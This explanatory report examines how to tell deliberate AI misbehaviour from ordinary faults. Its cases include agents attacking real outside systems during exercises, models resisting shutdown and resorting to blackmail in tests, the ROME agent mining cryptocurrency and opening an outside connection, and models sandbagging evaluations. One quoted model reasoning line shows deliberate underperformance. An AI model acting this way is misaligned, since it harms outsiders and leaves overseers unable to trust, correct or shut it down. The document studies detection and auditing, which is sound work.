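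The model usually gave up the attack as soon as it read the reminder, so it probably did not have a fixed aim of attacking outsiders. Its behaviour fits better with a strong tendency to finish the assigned task, which can outweigh a limit that the model has read and briefly obeyed. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the task in any of the incidents. Still, nobody wanted the model to finish the exercise by attacking outsiders, so the behaviour can count as deviation even if the goal came from the prompt.

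Resampling has weaknesses too. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses to the agent's commands. AI graders classified most of the results. The reruns also started partway through a run that already contained misbehaviour, so they may exaggerate how readily the model would begin such an attack.

### What stopped the other models

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the website it had found as real. When Anthropic asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Its explanation was that the exercise's organizers had probably made an arrangement with the company.

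Further evidence that the company was real should therefore have made little difference, while evidence about permission should have mattered. Anthropic found both results when it reran the model.

| Added evidence | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system prohibiting access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
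| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 was thus wrong about whether it had permission, not about whether the system was real. It was also careless, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorized it to attack a real company's system, it always admitted that nobody had.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did behave differently, but the contrast is easy to overstate because the notices gave Opus 4.7 an explicit prohibition, whereas Mythos 5 had to interpret most of the signs it was shown. An explicit reminder about scope usually stopped Mythos 5 too, at least at first. The clearer difference is that Mythos 5 could acknowledge that a system might be real and still go ahead, while Opus 4.7 relied on a belief about permission that it abandoned when challenged.

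The internal research model did try to work out whether the internet was real, but after about 50,000 tokens it reached the wrong conclusion. In that time it treated 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece in isolation judged 66% to be real.

The model eventually stopped on its own, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the probability that it would stop within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. But if the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might continue indefinitely. It stopped in every rerun when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and continued in every rerun when Anthropic inserted a statement that the company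 was simulated.

In another experiment, Anthropic told this model that it could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. The model always ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, which is hard to reconcile with a desire to attack other systems. The lack of a way out probably contributed to the Opus 4.6 incident too, although Anthropic has studied that incident in less depth.

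### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Its classifier examined training episodes for five models and found mild biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of them. For example, a model might argue that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rate did not rise during training, so training didn't seem to be consistently rewarding this reasoning.

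In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved tasks using websites or other software, and some had no working solution. The surroundings were in fact simulated, but training in so many artificial environments may have made the model too ready to reach the same conclusion elsewhere.

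Anthropic probably made matters worse when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. It released the other, partly because staff found it more usable and suspected that the extra tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

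In a later experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 before their training diverged. This is good evidence that the tasks help, but it doesn't show that their absence caused the original problem, since the released model also improved without them.

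In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so these runs can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

### Shutdown resistance

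An earlier, simpler experiment showed that a conflict between instructions can easily look like a wrong aim. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that models sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still answered later problems.

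*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses Palisade's fuller results for 13 models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the prompt said shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

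Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models could not tell which instruction took priority. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a similar test 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
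| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The fourth condition should have made resistance more likely if the model wanted to survive. The last condition removed the conflict between the two tasks, and resistance disappeared without any clarification. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions.

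The first figure overstates the resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even saving work or looking at a file. Their clarified instruction changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. The condition with no conflict gives clearer evidence that the models were trying to finish the task.

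Gemini's reasoning supports this explanation. In 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original conditions, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. With an instruction to allow shutdown, fewer runs were non-compliant, and 89% of those included the same speculation.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agreed that it came largely from a drive to complete tasks. They also pointed out that the clarified instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They objected more broadly that someone who searches enough can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. How easily researchers found the behaviour is therefore relevant, and Palisade says it found shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried.

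People still disagree about what obedience shows. In a comment on the DeepMind study, a reader argued that a model may well recognize that staying on helps its task, and comply only because it gives more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that this differs greatly from a goal the model carries from one situation to another, because users can change a goal given in a prompt. Another reader suggested testing a goal learned in training instead of one given in a prompt, which would address this difference directly.

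Removing a conflict doesn't always remove the behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their planned replacement had the same aims. But the behaviour also depended on the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a later experiment in which the prompt no longer told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

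Thorstad concludes that Palisade's results are weak evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe. They come from one harmless task, and most of the resistance that continued under clearer instructions came from one model. But they do show that operators can't assume an agent will put a shutdown request ahead of its task.

### What a convincing experiment needs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were impressed by episodes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had prompted Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentences" were mostly repeated requests for food.

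Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that work on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, lacks controls and hypotheses, has unclear theory, and exaggerates its interpretations. They want studies to report how often a behaviour occurs, include comparisons that rule out a simpler explanation, and state what would count as scheming. They also suggest keeping the conflict in a test but changing the story around it. If a model also wavers between two desserts when its instructions contradict each other, its wavering over shutdown may not be evidence of anything specific to survival.

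Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that the danger is too great to wait for such rigour. They accept that early reports are sometimes justified, but argue that the importance of a risk shouldn't change how people judge the evidence for it.

The DeepMind study meets most of these requirements. It states two competing explanations, reports rates from large samples, and includes a condition without the conflict. Its main weakness is that it covers only one kind of task. Palisade also reported rates and varied its instructions, but its original test could not distinguish a desire to survive from a desire to finish the maths. The experiment in which models misjudged records to influence later training has a particularly good control, because only the stated consequence differed between conditions.

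Anthropic's study of its incidents has strong controls. The incidents were real, not provoked by an invented story, and the company compared behaviour with and without particular pieces of evidence. The study is weaker on stating hypotheses in advance, because its researchers chose what to test after reading the transcripts. *Model Incrimination* recommends starting this way, by forming hypotheses from the reasoning text and then testing them by changing the environment. Because nobody can check the true motive, it treats agreement between independent experiments as the standard of evidence.

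Planning comparisons in advance can also prevent researchers from being misled by regression to the mean. Suppose they try 100 prompts a few times each, choose the one with the most misbehaviour, and then change a detail. The rate will probably fall even if the detail has no effect, because that prompt ranked first partly by chance. *Propensity Inference* (2026) was designed to avoid this problem while measuring how 12 features of the environment influence misbehaviour.

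By these standards, Anthropic's best-supported findings are about what changed Mythos 5's actions. The company's suggestion that the model knowingly risked real harm relies more on answers to follow-up questions, and those answers changed with the wording of the question. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can look for explanations it missed.

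## When waste or weak performance is a sign of deviation

Most agents that run up a large bill, make slow progress or score badly have an ordinary fault. Occasionally, though, waste is the first sign that an agent has deviated from its task. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that computers it was using to train an agent model called ROME were also mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked for.

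### The ROME case

Mining cryptocurrency means doing large numbers of calculations in return for digital money, and it can run on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes how the team discovered the mining. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic.

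But the violations recurred across several runs, at irregular times. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. None of this had been visible in the training curves, probably because a score for completing tasks doesn't measure what else the chips are doing.

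This is good evidence that the mining came from code the agent ran. According to the report, the task instructions did not call for mining, and the tasks did not require it. Random error is also unlikely to explain it, because mining needs suitable software and an account to receive the proceeds, and few accidental errors would provide both.

It is less clear who wanted the mining. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one of them contained a hidden mining program, the agent could have started it just by installing or testing the code. The cause would then be external, even though the traffic would still have coincided with the agent's actions. In June 2026 the Chinese cybersecurity body CNCERT warned of similar traps, malicious add-ons for AI agents that can trick users into running mining software, as Chang (2026) reports in *China sounds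 alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*. ROME's developers later planted malicious files in repositories to train and test their agents' safety, but in their account of the incident they don't report ruling out a hidden mining program.

The account also gives no dates, log excerpts or number of episodes, and it doesn't say how much currency the mining produced or who received it. Knowing the recipient would be especially useful, because currency sent to known criminals would suggest that an outsider was responsible, while currency sent to a wallet the agent had set up for itself would suggest that the agent was.

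It is not even clear which model was acting as the agent. The report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section on preparing training data. Other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, generated some of ROME's training data.

*Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. This could mean that the agent sought money as an instrumental subgoal, or only that mining was a by-product of training. Evidence that the agent could use the money or tried to spend it would support the first reading, but the report contains none. On the second reading, the agent may have happened to mine during a few successful attempts, and training may then have strengthened the habit. Comparing the rewards of episodes with and without mining would help to test this, but the report doesn't include that comparison.

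Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team tightened its restrictions and changed its training, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to press questions. A later Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet. This finding is hard to reconcile with the outside connection in the ROME report, unless Reuters didn't count that connection as an escape. The mining was very unlikely to be ordinary inefficiency, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it was deviation or the work of an outsider.

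### What each explanation predicts

Most cases are less striking than mining. A high bill, a late project or a poor test result can have many explanations, so an investigator has to look for details that distinguish between them.

| Question | Ordinary inefficiency predicts | Deviation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the resources go? | Into repeated failures, abandoned work and idle machines | Into something that serves another outcome, such as money, spare computing power or an unearned pass |
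| Does the loss vary with incentives or observation? | Hardly, if the task stays equally hard | It grows when there is something to gain and may shrink when someone is watching |
| Does it persist when the task gets easier? | It shrinks | It may persist, because difficulty was not the cause |
| Does it serve one outcome by several routes? | Different faults have different results | Different actions lead to the same result |
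| Does the agent conceal it? | Reports omit good and bad news alike | Reports omit or disguise this loss in particular |

For high cost, the first row is usually the most informative. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents, including cases of agents stuck in loops and uncontrolled use of resources. A loop that repeats a failed command costs money and achieves nothing, which is consistent with ordinary inefficiency. But some of the tests deliberately tried to exhaust resources, and waste that a tester provokes has an external cause.

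An agent's persistence is weak evidence about its aims. Amir (2026) reports in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* that agents Tencent was testing made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. They were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. The effort was far out of proportion to the question, but it all seems to have gone into answering it, as their task required. Working around another company's defences might still be deviation. To decide that, one would need to know what limits the agents had read and understood, which the number of attempts doesn't show.

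Comparing an agent's speed across tasks can help show whether it is stalling or the work is hard. For example, an agent might take three times as long to build a system for monitoring AI agents as to build a payment system. If the monitoring system is harder to build, the agent should be just as slow on equally hard work unrelated to oversight. If the agent is stalling, it should work faster when the same code is meant to monitor factory machines.

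A low score leaves fewer traces than waste does, because a wrong answer doesn't use up resources or send them elsewhere. The second and third rows therefore matter more here. A weak model should do badly on hard questions whatever the consequences, whereas a model that is holding back should do worst where a high score would put it at a disadvantage, even on questions it can easily answer.

None of these predictions is certain. An agent that aims to get a passing score by any means will stop cheating once honest work succeeds, so a loss that disappears on easier tasks doesn't rule out deviation. An agent that isn't deviating may also become more careful when told that someone is watching, much as it would after a reminder.

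### Telling sandbagging from inability

A model sandbags when it performs below its ability for a reason connected with the test or the task. A low score can also come from inability or from under-elicitation, where the test fails to bring out an ability the model has, for instance because the model misreads the required format. Showing that the model has the ability rules out inability but doesn't distinguish sandbagging from under-elicitation.

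One way to look for hidden ability is to damage the model slightly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to models' weights. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it destroys the ability itself, so the score may rise. They tried 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns and calculated

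improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Across the main experiments, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging models had been told to do badly. Others were password-locked, which means researchers had trained them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

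In the most realistic experiment, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but then read a note in which a developer wrote that nobody would deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in one wrong attempt it wrote in its reasoning, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the incentive in their reasoning.

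Tice and colleagues also reversed the incentive, so that the note threatened not to deploy a model that did badly. The improvement ratio was 1.075, compared with 1.515 under the original note. The model's ability and the problems were the same, so the drop in performance depended on the incentive, as deviation predicts. Together with the written reasoning, this is strong evidence of sandbagging in that setting. But the test used one model, 30 easy problems and a note that spelled out the consequences, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method would catch sandbagging learned in training. The ratio is also biased upward, because it is based on the best of hundreds of noisy versions of the model, some of which will do well by luck.

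#### The auditing exercise

A harder trial came a year later. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, at AISI and two partner organizations, set one team to build models and another to find the sandbaggers among them. The first team password-locked two models and made three harmless ones, some with odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, and then 80 more with it. They gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

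| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless and weak | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had called all five harmless, they would have been right about three. The rules may have inflated their confidence, because they could win only by assigning every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

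The auditors initially missed Cedar because its builders had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, which made its deliberate mistakes look genuine. In an earlier practice round, the two sandbagging models had learned from a model told to perform badly, and they sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. The auditors identified one of the two and did not wrongly flag any harmless model.

Inability can easily look like sandbagging, as it did with Yew. This model was a copy of a small model with extra layers that only made it seem larger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts flagged a score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

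#### Training as a test

The most useful test was further training. The auditors trained a model many times on one correct solution to a task and measured how much its score on the whole set of tasks rose. If one example produces a large gain, the model probably had the ability already, because a single solution can't teach much. This test exposed Cedar, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

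But harmless models also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and on a set of reasoning problems, so did a model the auditors knew to be honest. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's gain also overstated its sandbagging. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training had evidently brought out or taught more than Oak was hiding.

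The example also has to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking at all. For open-ended research, people may be unable to write an example solution. Reinforcement learning could be used instead, but only if the model sometimes makes a good attempt.

Noise worked poorly under these conditions. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the two sandbaggers held back and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Cedar often improved with noise even after the researchers had unlocked it with its password. Taylor and colleagues concluded that adding noise wasn't a reliable way to distinguish sandbagging from under-elicitation. They had used a somewhat different kind of noise, but a more important difference was probably why the models underperformed. Noise had typically about doubled the score of models instructed to do badly.

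They advise developers to use training to bring out any hidden ability, whether or not sandbagging can be proved. That is sensible for someone who needs to know what a model can do, but it doesn't explain why the model had been underperforming. The exercise also can't give reliable error rates for any method, because it involved one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the practice round.

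### Combining the evidence

Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Let D be deviation and E₁, E₂ and E₃ be three observations. If the observations are independent once we know whether D is true, then

odds after = odds before × P(E₁ | D)/P(E₁ | not D) × P(E₂ | D)/P(E₂ | not D) × P(E₃ | D)/P(E₃ | not D)

Each fraction compares how likely an observation is if a run involves deviation with how likely it is if the run doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of a company's suspicious runs involves deviation, so the odds of deviation start at 1 to 99. An investigator then learns three things about one of these runs.

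| Observation | If deviation | If not | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill is unusually high | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| The extra machines made something of value outside the task | 40% | 2% | 20 | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| The agent's report leaves the machines out | 50% | 10% | 5 | 200 to 99 | 67% |

The high bill adds little evidence of deviation, because ordinary faults cause high bills too. The strongest evidence is what the machines were doing. Even with all three observations, the chance that the run was not deviation is about one in three. This result also depends on the starting odds of deviation, for the same reason that most alerts about rare events are false. If those odds are 1 to 999, the same evidence raises the probability of deviation to only 17%.

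The calculation fails if the observations share a harmless cause. Perhaps most of the innocent runs in which machines did outside work involved a background program that the agent never noticed. The agent could hardly have reported it, so the omission might occur in, say, 40% of those runs instead of 10%. The third ratio is then 50/40, or 1.25, and the probability of deviation falls from 67% to 34%. If the omission were equally likely with or without deviation, the probability would stay at 29%.

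In the auditing exercise, Baobab's odd habits distorted the results of both the tools that read its transcripts and the probes that searched its activations for signs of deception. An auditor who treated the two results as independent evidence would have counted the same harmless habits twice.

Outside interference, like an ordinary fault, is an alternative to deviation. Suppose that of 1,000 costly runs, 980 have ordinary faults, 10 involve a wrong aim and 10 contain a program hidden by an outsider. Suppose also that mining never results from an ordinary fault but occurs in one of the runs with a wrong aim and five of those with a hidden program. Mining would then rule out an ordinary fault, but an outsider would be five times as likely as a wrong aim to be the cause. These numbers are invented, but they show why the ROME team's logs are not enough to establish deviation without some evidence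 about where the mining program came from.

### Evidence against deviation

Some observations should lower the odds of deviation. If the extra machines ran useless jobs as often as valuable ones, and that is ten times more likely without deviation, the odds in the example drop from 200:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%. It would also count against deviation if repairing one faulty command stopped the loss everywhere and the agent found no other way to cause it, if the loss stayed the same when its supposed benefit disappeared, or if a model did not improve after several correct demonstrations.

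An agent's openness about its waste is weaker evidence against deviation. An agent that reports its own waste is probably not hiding anything, but it may still have deviated. Some models in Anthropic's simulated laboratory interfered openly with an experiment they objected to. A learned habit may also serve an unintended outcome without the agent ever writing about it, in which case the agent has nothing to conceal.

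Present methods can't settle some cases. A model that gains ten points from one demonstration could be a mild sandbagger or another Baobab. If a model holds back only on open-ended research, there may be no correct solution to train it on and no agreed score to compare. Taylor and colleagues also point out that developers may hide an ability themselves, if their attempt to remove dangerous knowledge fails and the model keeps the knowledge without showing it. Such a model would fail the test and improve sharply with training, as Cedar did, but its low score would be what its developers intended.
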